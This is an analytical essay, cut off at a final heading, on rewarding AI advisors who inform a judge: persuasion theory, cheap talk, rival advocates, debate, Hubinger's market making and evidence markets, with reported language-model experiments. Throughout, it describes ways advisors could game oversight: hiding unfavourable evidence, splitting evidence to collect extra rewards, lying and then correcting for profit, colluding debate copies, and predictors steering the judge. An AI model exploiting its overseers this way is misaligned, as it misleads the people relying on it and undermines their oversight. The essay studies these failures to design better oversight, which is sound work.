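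Hiding a result needn't matter if the judge knows that the investigation took place. Only an implicating result is worth hiding, so the judge infers it from the advisor's silence and moves to 50% anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that allowing a sender to conceal results changes nothing, provided that the judge knows which investigation the sender chose and the sender can't fake a result. The judge can infer less from silence when unsure whether the advisor has investigated. A judge who thinks there is an even chance that no investigation happened will move only to 37.5% on hearing nothing. A judge who ignores silence will stay at 30% about defendants who are 50% likely to be guilty. The advisor's average reward then rises from 0.28 to 0.35 bits, although it has told the judge less.

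Selective reporting misleads the judge more when there is plenty of evidence to choose from. Suppose there are ten independent forensic tests, each of which is positive for 80% of guilty people and 20% of innocent ones. If five are positive and five negative, they cancel out, and the judge's probability of guilt should stay at 30%. If the advisor shows only the five negatives and the judge takes them for all the tests there were, that probability falls to 0.04% and the advisor receives almost the full reward of 0.88 bits. Showing only the five positives would raise the probability to 99.8%, which leaves slightly more doubt because the judge already leaned towards innocence. With six positives and four negatives, the advisor shows only the six positives, and the judge ends at 99.9% when all ten results justify only 87%.

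In this example the judge always ends up on the side that the full set of tests supports, but is far too confident in it. An agreement reward would do worse, because an advisor assigned to the prosecution would show the positive results every time. This result depends, though, on evidence for the two sides being equally strong and equally easy to find. The buggy program from the earlier sections fails this condition, because a batch of passing tests is always easy to find.

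There is some evidence about how far language-model judges discount for selection. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had seven language models argue for claims drawn from debate websites and similar collections. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judged the arguments and gave its stance on a seven-point scale. Over 475 claims, the best persuader, DeepSeek-R1, moved the judge 0.23 points towards its side with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved it 0.06 and 0.62 points.

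A Bayesian judge's belief can't shift, on average, towards whichever side the advisor argues for. Its decisions still can, as the prosecutor's 60% conviction rate shows, but a seven-point scale leaves less room for this than a single threshold does. An average shift of more than a point therefore suggests that the judge didn't account for how the advisor selected its arguments. Human reviewers found the judge's updates reasonable, but a judge can react sensibly to each argument and still ignore that selection. The size of the shift also depended greatly on the judge. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved the original judge by 0.23 points and another small model, Mistral-7B, by 1.48.

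Cheng and You report that the advisors' behaviour fits the theory. Persuasion worked best when the judge began with medium to high confidence in the claim, which is close to the theory's prediction that persuaders gain most at intermediate beliefs. Stronger models also varied their messages more as a conversation went on, which Cheng and You take as a sign of adaptive disclosure. That is a loose proxy, since a model can vary its wording without varying what it reveals. They also trained a small model with reinforcement learning, using the judge's shift in belief as the reward. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points, and gains generally rose with two judges it hadn't trained against. Many of the claims were matters of opinion, so the experiment can't show whether any judge ended up better informed.

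### Talk without evidence

So far the advisor could hide a test result but not invent one. But much of what an AI tells a judge comes with no evidence. Economists call messages that are free to send and can't be checked *cheap talk*, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of it in 1982. Suppose a repair will use up some fraction of a budget, with every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely. A contractor knows the fraction. The client wants to set aside exactly that much, and the contractor wants the client to set aside a little more, by an amount b.

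If the client believed every figure, the contractor would inflate each one by b, so precise figures can't be trusted. Vague statements can be. Say that the contractor names only a range, and the client sets aside the midpoint of that range. The contractor has no reason to lie if, at each boundary between two ranges, it is indifferent between their midpoints. This means that its ideal amount at the boundary t, which is t + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints. If the boundaries on either side are s and u, the condition is

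(s + 2t + u)/4 = t + b, or u − t = (t − s) + 4b

Each range has to be longer than the one below it by 4b, so a larger bias allows fewer ranges. There can be up to seven with b = 0.01, but only two with b = 0.12, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. Once b reaches 0.25, the contractor's words carry no information.

An advisor rewarded only for reducing the judge's entropy doesn't care which answer the judge believes. If the judge believes whatever the advisor says, the full-disclosure result holds only in the weak sense that honesty earns as much as lying. If finding the answer also takes any work, a confident guess is better for the advisor than either, because it earns the same reward without the work.

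Hasani Balyani and colleagues turned the Crawford–Sobel model into a test of eight language models. Each model received the true number, the bias b and the payoff rule, and then sent a short message. A statistical program, fitted to the messages and the true numbers, acted as the judge. The study used five levels of bias and 200 true numbers in each condition. Some instructions were neutral, some stressed the model's own payoff, and some stressed honesty. With later additions, the study logged 39,569 calls to the models.

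| Bias b | Most ranges possible in theory | Information conveyed in theory | Information the models conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 100% | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 18% | 82% |

The last two columns show what share of the uncertainty about the true number the messages removed, with numbers sorted into 20 bins. The models' figures exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its calls.

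The models' reports gave the judge far more information than a strategic advisor's would. The models reported the true number plus their bias. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The fitted judge subtracted the bias, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. Telling them to maximize their payoff made almost no difference.

This is not good evidence of honesty. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that, against a judge fitted to the messages, vagueness would have left the models with a higher loss than openness did. When told how many ranges the theory allows, the four reasoning models often named a correct range (Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of messages), while the other four almost never did. Adopting the ranges raised the model's own loss in 29 of 32 conditions. How these models would behave where vagueness lowers their loss remains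 untested. A person who took the inflated numbers at face value would also do worse than the fitted judge, because their estimate would be too high by the full b.

The original scoring program read the first number in each message as an estimate, an error that matters for any reward based on a judge's beliefs. At b = 0.01, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 named the exact theoretical range in 80% of its messages, but the program confused range labels with endpoints and scored the messages as conveying 17% of the information. Correcting the error raised the figure to 54%. Training on the first score would have penalized the model for clear, correct statements because the judge misread them.

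### Adding a rival

A judge who can't infer what one advisor is hiding may do better with two. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, considers parties who can conceal information but not falsify it. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains that a sophisticated judge in this model draws conclusions from what a party leaves out. An unsophisticated judge learns only what the parties present, and so benefits from hearing several with conflicting interests, because one may want to reveal what another hides. This is the main theoretical reason to think that rivalry could make up for a judge's naivety, but it assumes that some party already has the information and wants it known.

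Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask how to get people to look for information. They assume pay can depend only on the decision, not on the evidence. Suppose evidence might exist for a policy, against it, or both, and conflicting findings leave the status quo in place. A single investigator who has found evidence on one side can only lose by finding evidence on the other, because conflicting findings lead to the same decision, and so the same pay, as no findings. The solution is to hire one advocate for each side and reward each only if the decision goes its way. If a search costs 1 and succeeds half the time, an advocate wins when it finds something and its rival doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time. A prize of 4 then just covers the cost of searching.

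An uncertainty-reduction reward has the same flaw as the single investigator's contract, even though it depends on beliefs rather than decisions. For example, a judge might start with 50% confidence in an answer, with one piece of evidence that would raise this to 80% and another that would return it to 50%. The advisor gains 0.28 bits of reward by presenting the first piece and loses them by presenting the second, so it will present only the first. An information-gain reward avoids this because it also rewards correcting an overconfident judge.

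Dewatripont and Tirole's case for partisans may extend beyond contracts tied to decisions. Kim (2014) finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, and extends the analysis to contracts that depend on the information provided. But according to *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009), an adviser who disagrees more with the decision-maker works harder to find evidence but discloses less of it.

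The order in which the advocates report also matters. Beniers and colleagues extend the advocates model to two periods. If both sides search in both periods, a discovery by one side in the first can leave the other with no reason to continue. The payer can fix this only by rewarding a draw as well, which means paying the advocates more than is needed to compensate them for their effort. If the second advocate starts after the first has reported, the payer can set the second's prize according to what the first found. This is cheaper, but it takes longer or leaves less time for each search.

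Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, return to the model in which information is free and senders choose their investigations in advance. A sender can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away, so an outcome is stable only if no sender would gain by revealing more.

Suppose a defence lawyer joins the prosecutor's courtroom. The prosecutor's plan leaves 60 defendants with exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, and the judge convicts them all. The defence can run a further test that proves a few of them guilty and leaves the rest slightly under 50%, so the judge acquits almost everyone. The prosecutor then has a reason to investigate the acquitted group again. This continues until the judge is certain about every defendant, because at any belief strictly between 0 and 100%, one side or the other would want to reveal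 more. In equilibrium, the judge learns the truth even though neither lawyer cares about it.

Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that zero-sum rivals always end in full disclosure when their payoffs are sufficiently nonlinear in the judge's belief. If two debaters split a reward in proportion to the judge's final probability, their payoffs are linear, so neither expects to gain by adding information. Every outcome is then stable, including one in which both say nothing. A win-or-lose verdict gives stronger incentives to disclose in this model. The result is different if debaters already know the facts before choosing what to say, because the side favored by the truth then wants to show it.

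A laboratory experiment with people gives the theory some support. In Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion*, a lone sender used a noisy signal, like the prosecutor, and receivers followed its suggestion. Two competing senders, who spoke in turn, revealed more in total. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models many similar senders, each promoting its own proposal, and finds that each discloses more as the number of senders grows, with full disclosure in the limit.

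### Rivals that share a blind spot

Collina and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to a market of AI models. Their central assumption is that some weighted average of the models' goals comes close to the user's goal, even if no single model's goal does. In their example, several drug companies each sponsor a medical model whose goal is good treatment for patients, but with a bias towards the sponsor's drugs. Averaging the models' goals cancels out the biases and leaves the shared goal of good treatment.

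Under this assumption, they prove that a user who consults all the models does as well in every equilibrium as with one perfectly aligned model, provided such a model could have led the user to the best action. A version for less rational users requires that the aligned model could convey roughly how good each action is. If the user tests the models and then picks one, the guarantee needs no further assumption about what the user or the models know, but the models' goals must still average out to the user's. Conflict between the models isn't enough, because models that aimed only at sales would average out to a goal that gives no weight to patients.

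The experiments mainly test whether a blend of goals can beat the best single goal. In one, a language model with a handwritten prompt stood in for the human, and 100 rewordings of that prompt represented the AIs. All of them rated 1,000 ethical scenarios, and the best blend matched the simulated human much better than any single persona did. A comparison of language models' and real people's answers to opinion polls gave the same result. In small simulated markets, users did at least as well as the theory predicts. The experiments don't show that deployed models would reach an equilibrium, or that users could work out each model's policy, as the main theorem requires.

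Collina and colleagues argue that if each model's goal equals the user's plus a random error, the average of many models' goals will be close to the user's. This works if the errors are independent, since the average of 100 models then has 1% of the error variance of one. But models that learned from the same data or from each other's outputs may have correlated errors. If the correlation is 0.5, the average of 100 models still has just over half the error variance of one, and adding more models barely helps. For example, if every medical model favours the same drug, their average will favour it too.

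Debate assigns two copies of one model opposite sides to argue, which creates a conflict of interest whatever their training but doesn't give them different knowledge. The truth comes out in Gentzkow and Kamenica's courtroom because each lawyer can run any test, including one that settles the case. If both copies overlook the same bug in a program or misremember the same fact, neither can expose the error, and a judge who sees them agree may become more confident for no good reason. Copies might also find it easier to collude, and in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model collusion removes the pressure to disclose.

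## Paying for changed minds

A judge can't always count on one advisor to expose what a rival hides. Katja Grace's "How to buy a truth from a liar" describes a method that requires only one advisor, whom the judge need not trust. The judge asks a yes-or-no question, sets a deadline, and pays a fee each time the advisor's evidence changes the judge's answer.

### A fee for every change of mind

Grace's argument works backwards from the deadline. Suppose that time is nearly up and the judge's current answer isn't the one that the expert's full evidence supports. An expert who cares only about fees will hand over the remaining evidence, change the judge's mind once more and collect another fee. The judge therefore finishes with the answer that the full evidence supports, but may never see all of that evidence.

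This assumes that the judge can confirm that each piece of evidence is genuine, though the judge doesn't need to confirm that the expert has shown everything. The expert also needs enough time before the deadline to present the rest. The judge must respond to evidence, although Grace thinks it is enough if the full evidence has some chance of changing their mind. The final answer is also limited by what the expert knows, so a fee can't reveal a bug in a program if the expert has never noticed it.

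The judge could cheat by changing their mind and not admitting it. Grace proposes tying the declared answer to an action that the judge must take at the deadline. A judge who has secretly concluded that a program is broken would then have to release it to avoid paying the fee. If no action depends on the answer, the judge can commit to a bet instead.

The expert may want something besides fees. A contractor who will earn $10,000 if the judge releases the program won't reveal the bug for $100. The last fee has to be more than what the expert gains from the wrong answer, and the judge may not know how much that is.

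Still, the scheme can reward an expert for talking an overconfident judge out of a wrong answer. It also applies to questions about what someone ought to do, which may never have a ground truth. Grace notes that the expert needn't share the judge's values.

### Taking the long way round

Paying for each change of verdict lets an expert collect several fees for one net change. In the earlier courtroom example, the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty before the judge sees ten forensic tests, six positive and four negative. The judge convicts at 50% or above, and the ten results together justify 87%. An expert who presents them all at once changes the verdict once and earns one fee, while an expert who alternates positive and negative results changes it nine times and earns nine. The judge ends at 87% either way, as Grace's argument predicts.

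Rewarding an advisor for how far the judge's probability moves has the same flaw. An advisor who takes the judge straight from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.4. One who first shows something that lowers the probability to 0.2, then shows the evidence that raises it to 0.9, earns 0.3 plus 0.7, or 1.0.

In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger reports that Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, considered Grace's scheme and eventually judged it untenable. A liar who plans ahead will split information into arbitrarily small pieces to earn the most. Splitting earns more only if the pieces move the judge in different directions, as small pieces of real evidence usually do. Suppose a judge starts at 50% and moves one percentage point at a time, up or down with equal chance, until certain. This takes 2,500 steps on average and earns the advisor 25, compared with 0.5 for revealing the answer at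 once. With steps a tenth as large, the advisor earns 250, and the reward grows without limit as the steps shrink.

Under Frankel and Kamenica's squared distance, an advisor earns nothing extra on average by presenting evidence in pieces, but one who already knows what each piece shows can choose an order that earns more. If the overseer's belief moves from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to 0.9, the advisor earns 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58, compared with 0.16 if it moves directly from 0.5 to 0.9.

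### Scores that add up

An advisor can't profit from the detour if its reward is the change in the judge's proper score, measured against the truth. Write S(p) for the score that the judge's probability p earns once someone knows the answer. If the judge moves from p₀ to p₁ and then to p₂, the advisor receives

[S(p₁) − S(p₀)] + [S(p₂) − S(p₁)] = S(p₂) − S(p₀)

The middle terms cancel however many steps there are, so the sum is called *telescoping*. With the log score in bits, if the answer turns out to be yes, the advisor loses 1.32 bits for the move from 0.5 to 0.2 and earns 2.17 for the move from 0.2 to 0.9. The total is 0.85 bits, the same as for moving directly from 0.5 to 0.9. If the answer is no, the advisor loses 2.32 bits by either route. Unlike under the squared rule, the total matches that of the direct move for every sequence of moves, not just on average, so it doesn't matter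 what the advisor knew in advance.

The economist Robin Hanson (1993) proposed a similar way to fund science, an "information prize" that pays for changes in a patron's estimated probabilities. A patron may want to know, for example, how far sea levels will rise under various greenhouse emissions without knowing which research would help. The patron subsidizes an automatic broker that buys and sells assets whose value depends on the eventual answer. Researchers who learn something trade with the broker. They profit when the question is settled, or earlier if their results convince other people to buy the assets from them. Early payment is possible only if those buyers expect the answer to come out eventually.

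Hanson also described a way to afford expensive judging for ordinary prizes. A patron with $10,000 can gamble it for a 1% chance of a $1 million prize. If the gamble succeeds, a small fraction of the prize pays for careful judging, and if it fails, there is no prize and nothing to judge. An AI developer could do much the same by having lawyers check one contract in a hundred and multiplying the reward for that contract by a hundred. The average reward would stay the same, but the rewards would be far noisier, which would probably slow training.

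Hanson later published the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, the standard version of the idea. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, set it out as follows. Traders arrive one after another, and each may replace the market's current probabilities with their own. When the answer comes, a trader whose predecessor gave it probability q and who gave it probability r receives

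β log r − β log q

The sponsor chooses β, which sets the size of the payments. With natural logarithms and a β of $100, a trader who moves the market's probability that a program works from 50% to 80% gains $47 if it works and loses $92 if it doesn't. Someone who then lowers the probability to 60% loses $29 if the program works and gains $69 if it doesn't. The intermediate probabilities cancel when the payments are added up, across traders as well as within each trader's own moves, so the sponsor pays only for the difference between the first probability and the last. If the market starts with n equally likely answers, the sponsor loses at most β log n, which is $69 here.

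### Several informed traders

When several traders have information, telescoping still protects the sponsor, but it no longer determines what each trader will do. Each trader's payment depends on where the others leave the price, so it matters when each one trades.

Suppose two testers have each run an independent test of a program that has a 50% chance of working, and each test is right 80% of the time. The first tester to report expects to earn 0.28 bits. The second expects only 0.18 bits, because the market price already reflects part of the information their test provides. The two results are *substitutes*, so each tester wants to report first.

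Now suppose two engineers each know which of two file formats their half of the program uses. The program works only if the formats match, and every combination is equally likely. The first engineer to publish their format leaves the price at 50% and earns nothing. The second can then move it to 0% or 100% and earn a whole bit. The two facts are *complements*, because neither is informative without the other. Both engineers would rather go second, so without a deadline they might wait forever.

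A trader can also profit by lying, which is worse than waiting. Suppose one trader knows the program works but announces a 20% chance that it does. A second trader, who has some weak reason for doubt, believes the announcement and lowers the estimate to 10%. The first then raises it to almost 100%. The first trader loses 1.32 bits on the false announcement and gains 3.32 on the correction, for a total of 2 bits, where honesty would have earned 1. The second trader loses the extra bit. The trick works only if the second trader believes the announcement, and it would be a serious worry with a group of AI advisors that learn from one another's statements.

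A developer who wants early disclosure should therefore care whether the advisors' knowledge overlaps. Models trained on similar data will mostly hold substitutes, which encourages them to report early. An advisor whose information is worth more when combined with another advisor's has reason to withhold it, even though the judge needs that information most.

### Market making

Hubinger's proposal turns the market into a way of training AI. It involves two models and a human judge. The *predictor* estimates what the judge will think at the end of the procedure, and the *adversary* looks for an argument that will change the estimate. For a yes-or-no question, one round of training goes like this:

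1. The predictor reads the question and any arguments so far, and gives a probability pₜ that the judge will finally answer yes.
2. The adversary, which can consult the predictor as often as it likes, writes an argument intended to move that probability as far as possible.
3. The procedure adds the argument to the transcript and returns to the first step, until the predictions stop changing or the rounds run out.
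4. The judge reads the whole transcript and gives a final probability, h.

The predictor's loss at each step is the log penalty measured against the judge's final belief,

−h log pₜ − (1 − h) log(1 − pₜ)

and the adversary's loss is minus the distance that its argument moves the prediction,

−|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary. The predictor should then immediately report what the judge would believe after hearing every relevant argument. The log penalty is lowest when pₜ equals h, so the judge's final belief takes the place of the ground truth in an ordinary scoring rule. This means training doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but the judge's final belief may still be wrong.

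The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can bet on an event and also influence it. If the price is 80%, a trader with a dollar can buy shares in "yes" and then raise the real chance to 90%, for an expected profit of 12.5 cents. Buying "no" and lowering the chance to 70% yields an expected profit of 50 cents. Hubinger observes that this profit behaves much like the distance between the price and the new chance, but with a different slope in each direction. The adversary's loss uses simple distance, which removes that difference and the extra incentive to argue against the side the market already favors. If the price stays put while such a trader is free to act, it presumably already reflects anything the trader could do.

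Each model must optimize only for the current step, a property that AI safety researchers call *myopia*. With the ten forensic tests, and a predictor that at first simply updates on what it reads, a myopic adversary starts by showing all six positive results, because that changes the prediction the most, from 30% to 99.9%. Its next best move is to show all four negative results, which lowers the prediction to 87% and leaves nothing more to reveal. An adversary that plans ahead alternates positive and negative results, and earns about 3.2 in total, compared with 0.8 for the myopic one.

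The predictor needs to be myopic for a different reason. Its early forecasts affect what the adversary says next, and so what the judge finally believes. A predictor that planned ahead could steer the judge towards a belief that is easy to forecast, much as a newspaper's AI might forecast a bank run because the forecast itself would make the run certain.

Hubinger calls the need for myopia "more of a feature than a bug". Other proposals also need some form of it. Debate, for example, needs models that ignore their rewards in later debates. He argues that this is difficult to check because a debater has to plan within its own debate, so an inspector must work out how far the planning extends. In market making, any planning over several steps is a sign of trouble. His point about what an inspector would look for is reasonable, but it depends on having tools that can detect planning inside a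 model.

Unlike Grace's expert, the adversary can make things up, so the scheme also needs a way to discourage lying. Hubinger proposes attaching to each argument a copy of the adversary from the time it wrote the argument, which the later adversary can question and inspect. Exposing a lie changes the predictor's prediction a lot, so the adversary earns a large reward for doing it at a later step. Because the adversary is myopic, the prospect of later exposure doesn't deter it directly. But the predictor learns from the judge's final beliefs that lies of this kind don't last, and stops changing its prediction in response to them, so the adversary no longer gains by telling them. If some falsehoods convince the judge and no available argument undoes them, the predictor will learn to report those as well. Hubinger acknowledges this and thinks debate has the same weakness.

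For questions with more than two answers, the predictor assigns probabilities to everything the judge might write. Hubinger expects somewhat better results than from debate, because the adversary can raise any convincing position, while two debaters can cover only two positions.

### What the judge can check

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that judging is harder in market making than in debate, because the judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments, not just decide which of two arguments is better.

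In Shah's example, a judge who can add only two numbers at a time has to judge the sum of a long list. In a debate over 1,024 numbers, one debater states the total and the sum of each half. If the total is wrong, either the two sums don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent points it out. After about ten halvings, they are arguing over two numbers that the judge can add. A market-making judge has no reason to believe the adversary about the sum of a half, so the judge has to see roughly a thousand additions.

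Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor, arguing that the total is z because the predictor gives x for the first half of the list and y for the second, and x + y = z. If the judge listens only to arguments of this form, a predictor that is right about short lists must also be right about longer ones, because the adversary could exploit any mistake. One argument is then enough for a list of any length.

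*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger's follow-up, develops this into proofs. The proofs assume that training finds the best possible models and that the judge is a computer program limited to polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some power of the question's length. Under these assumptions, plain debate gives correct answers to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Market making gives correct answers to at least the problems solvable in exponential time, and to every yes-or-no problem that a computer can decide if the arguments can point to texts too long for the judge to read. Hubinger stresses that the results show only that perfectly trained models would give the right answers, not that the judge could check them.

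That is also where Shah's objection applies. During training the predictor is often wrong, and a judge who trusts it will pass its mistakes on. The adversary could defend the claim that 8 − 5 = 2 by citing the predictor's belief that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend that belief by citing the first claim. Sums avoid this circularity because every claim rests on claims about shorter lists. For most questions people care about, it isn't obvious which cases are simpler. Hubinger maintained that a judge could in theory insist on an order that rules circles out. Shah answered that no real judge would manage it, though they agreed that experiments would help.

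In Shah's other example, there are 100 coins, 60 of them heads, and the judge has time to look at only ten. Both models can see all 100. The judge estimates the total number of heads as the heads seen so far plus half of the coins still hidden, so the estimate starts at 50 and each revealed coin moves it up or down by 0.5. If the adversary reveals coins at random and six of the ten are heads, the judge ends at 51. The predictor learns to predict about 51, although it has enough information to answer 60.

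Even if there is time for every coin, Shah doubted that training would settle on the truth. The adversary earns nothing if the predictor gives the right total from the start, but it can earn a little at every step by sometimes revealing a coin and sometimes saying nothing, which keeps the predictor guessing. Hubinger answered that such an adversary isn't myopic in the sense he intended, because it chooses its behaviour for the effect on what the predictor has learned to expect. He wanted an adversary that takes the predictor as given. When Shah asked how anyone would train that, Hubinger suggested inspecting the models' internals and using learning methods that at least create no incentive to look further, but he conceded that nobody knew whether this would work.

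I think Shah has the better of this exchange as far as training goes.

Computing rewards step by step doesn't stop two models from adapting to each other over millions of rounds, and an adversary can gradually learn to withhold information without planning to.

The stopping rule is another difficulty. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, describes market making with a fixed number of rounds, whereas Hubinger prefers to continue until the predictions settle. Another commenter asked what the predictor would do with a question much harder than any in its training, comparable to asking someone in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. With a fixed number of rounds, the predictor might report whatever the judge thought when the rounds ended. Hubinger said the answer depends on facts about neural networks that nobody really knows, and guessed that scaling up the methods of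 the time would produce a model that tried to deceive its users.

### A test with language models

The experiments so far have not included the training. Holmes built a toy version for a 2024 course, described in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*. It showed that open-weight language models could play the roles, but Holmes had not implemented the reinforcement learning.

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure with 16 models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Each model served both as predictor, giving a claim, its reasoning and a probability, and as adversary, writing an argument meant to shift that probability as far as possible. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or once the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the first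 and final judgments.

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Average gains for Alibaba's Qwen models ranged from 6 to 10 percentage points, and the 8-billion-parameter version gained at least 11 on every set. OpenAI's models gained 2.7 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but lost 1 point on questions about justice. OpenAI's two open-weight models did worse on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models benefit most because small ones can't follow the arguments and large ones have less room to improve. They also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate.

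These results provide little evidence about Hubinger's incentives, because no human gave a final belief and nobody rewarded the adversary for moving the prediction or the predictor for getting it right. The experiment measures whether a model improves its answer when another copy argues with it, and some of the gain may come from having up to ten attempts. The stopping rule is also loose, since it counts probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.6 as settled even though the verdict has changed twice. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith on both sides and did not test deceptive adversaries.

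### Paying for the evidence itself

A market price tells the judge what traders believe but not why. Hossain and colleagues propose a market that pays for evidence as well as for probabilities. It uses Hanson's rule, but β falls as good evidence accumulates. A trader who moves the market from q to r on the true answer, and whose evidence lowers β from β₁ to β₂, receives

β₂ log r − β₁ log q

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a smaller β brings the score closer to zero and earns the trader a profit. Suppose a trader leaves the price at 50% and submits evidence that lowers β from $100 to $90. The trader earns $6.93 whatever the answer. At a price of 90%, the same evidence earns $1.05 if the likelier answer is right and $23.03 if it isn't, or $3.25 on average. Evidence therefore earns the most on average when the market is least certain, and the trader can't lose money by providing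 it.

Hossain and colleagues show that the expected payment is β₁ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old probabilities to the trader's own, plus the fall in β times the entropy of the trader's belief. When the outcome is independent of the market, traders do best to state their true beliefs and submit all their evidence. Submitting evidence and a new probability together pays the same as submitting them one after the other. The sponsor's maximum loss, including evidence payments, is still the starting β times log n.

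Someone could flood the market with genuine but unhelpful evidence, such as more passing tests for a broken program. If the market rates that evidence highly, β falls, and a trader who later finds the bug earns less for correcting the price. Whether this happens depends on how the market measures quality, which the proofs leave almost entirely open.

The market can also settle a question that has no outside answer. Once it has collected a set number of pieces of evidence, it chooses an answer by lottery, with better odds for answers that a larger share of the evidence supports. The paper's running example is the question of which language model is better at a task. Traders submit test questions, and a model gains support by answering them correctly.

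The lottery is meant to discourage traders from withholding evidence. A trader who holds a tenth of the evidence might influence the result by hiding some of it, and a setting called the temperature limits how much. To guarantee that hiding evidence can't shift either of two models' chances by more than 5 percentage points, the temperature has to be at least 1. But at that temperature, a model that answers 70% of the questions correctly beats one that answers 50% only 55% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises this to 88% but removes the guarantee. Hossain and colleagues reply that the sponsor can ignore the lottery and count the evidence directly. That is fair, but then the useful product is the collected evidence, and the market price is a forecast of a lottery result that nobody uses.

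Someone still has to judge the quality of the evidence. Hossain and colleagues use a language model for this, and let traders stake money to dispute its decisions. An advisor that can get the model to overrate weak evidence will be paid for it, even if the price never moves.

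## Using a later report in place of the truth

A judge often can't tell how good a statement is on first hearing it, but may know better after hearing what others say about it. Several reward schemes therefore score each contribution against a later report from the same judge or another informant. Hubinger's market making, for example, scores the predictor against the judge's final belief. A later report is always available eventually, while the truth may never be known. But the report can be wrong, and anyone whose reward depends on it has a reason to influence it.

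### A claim and its correction

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh treat their seller's dilemma as a model of fact-checking. The striking fact that moves the buyer from 0.1 to 0.4 is a persuasive claim, and the context that brings the buyer back to 0.2 is a correction. They put the buyer's immediate gain from the claim alone at log 0.4 − log 0.1, or 1.39 in natural logarithms. Adding the correction reduces the gain to log 0.2 − log 0.1, or 0.69, which halves the seller's pay.

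These figures are the improvements in the buyer's log score if the event happens. If it doesn't, moving from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the score by log 0.9 − log 0.6, or 0.41. A buyer who now assigns the event a probability of 0.4 should weigh both cases, and expects to gain 0.4 × 1.39 − 0.6 × 0.41 = 0.31 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. This is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence given earlier as 0.45 bits. With the correction included, the expected gain falls to 0.04 nats.

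This second calculation uses Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's definition of what information is worth to someone who has just read it. It makes the problem look worse, because the correction now reduces the seller's pay by six-sevenths.

If the buyer waits for the correction and then scores each statement using the final belief of 0.2, the claim is worth −0.05 nats and the correction is worth 0.09 nats.

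### Paying at the end

The *marginal-value mechanism* turns this delayed assessment into a way of training AI. The developer runs as many copies of an advisor as necessary, all with the same knowledge. The first copy says something to help the judge with a decision. The next can add to it or dispute it, and so on, until a copy expects to do better by staying silent. After each statement, the judge notes what they would do if they had to decide at once. When the copies have finished, the judge uses everything they said to estimate how much each statement improved the decision. The copy that made statement n receives

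E[U(aₙ) − U(aₙ₋₁) | everything said] − cost of statement n

Here U is the payoff and aₙ is the action the judge noted after statement n. The cost might be the computing time to produce the statement or the judge's time to read it. The mechanism extends market making from forecasts to any kind of decision.

If statements carry no penalty, a copy that makes only the persuasive claim will lose 0.05 nats, because the next copy can earn 0.09 nats by correcting it. The first copy does better by giving the claim and the correction together, which earns 0.04 nats and leaves the next copy nothing to add.

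Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh work out what the copies would say if each correctly anticipated the others. A copy can get zero by staying silent, so it speaks only if its statement will still seem, at the end, to be worth the penalty for speaking. We call a first statement *secure* (their term is "inextensible") if every worthwhile reply to it has a worthwhile answer that is secure in turn. According to their theorem, the first copy makes the secure statement that seems most valuable to the judge on first hearing. All the others stay silent, so the judge's first assessment is also its final one.

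The proof has a gap. It treats any later statement worth making as a rebuttal of the one before, but a third statement may support the second. The second copy would then still gain from speaking. The theorem is more convincing when each statement reverses the one before.

Even in such an exchange, the copies may never give the best advice. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's counterexample, a judge must choose between two options and thinks the first is worth 1 and the second 0, when the reverse is true. One piece of evidence favours the second option, another seems to refute it, and a third shows that the refutation is wrong. A copy gives up almost nothing to present either of the first two pieces, but must give up 100 to present the third. If the first copy presents the evidence for the second option, the second copy can earn about 1 by presenting the apparent refutation, and no copy will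 give up 100 to win back 1. The first copy therefore says nothing, and the judge picks the wrong option.

An advisor reviewing a long contract could easily face this situation. It might know that one clause defeats the client's purpose, while a rival needs only a sentence to point out another clause that seems to fix the problem. Showing that the fix fails might take a lawyer a month. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the judge's loss can never exceed the cost of defending the right answer. That bound would be of little use in their example, where the defence costs 100 and only 1 is at stake.

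Some false claims are secure for the same reason. If refuting a false claim would take 100 times as much effort as the decision is worth, nobody will refute it. The first copy will then make that claim if it impresses the judge more than the alternatives.

### Flaws that nobody can find

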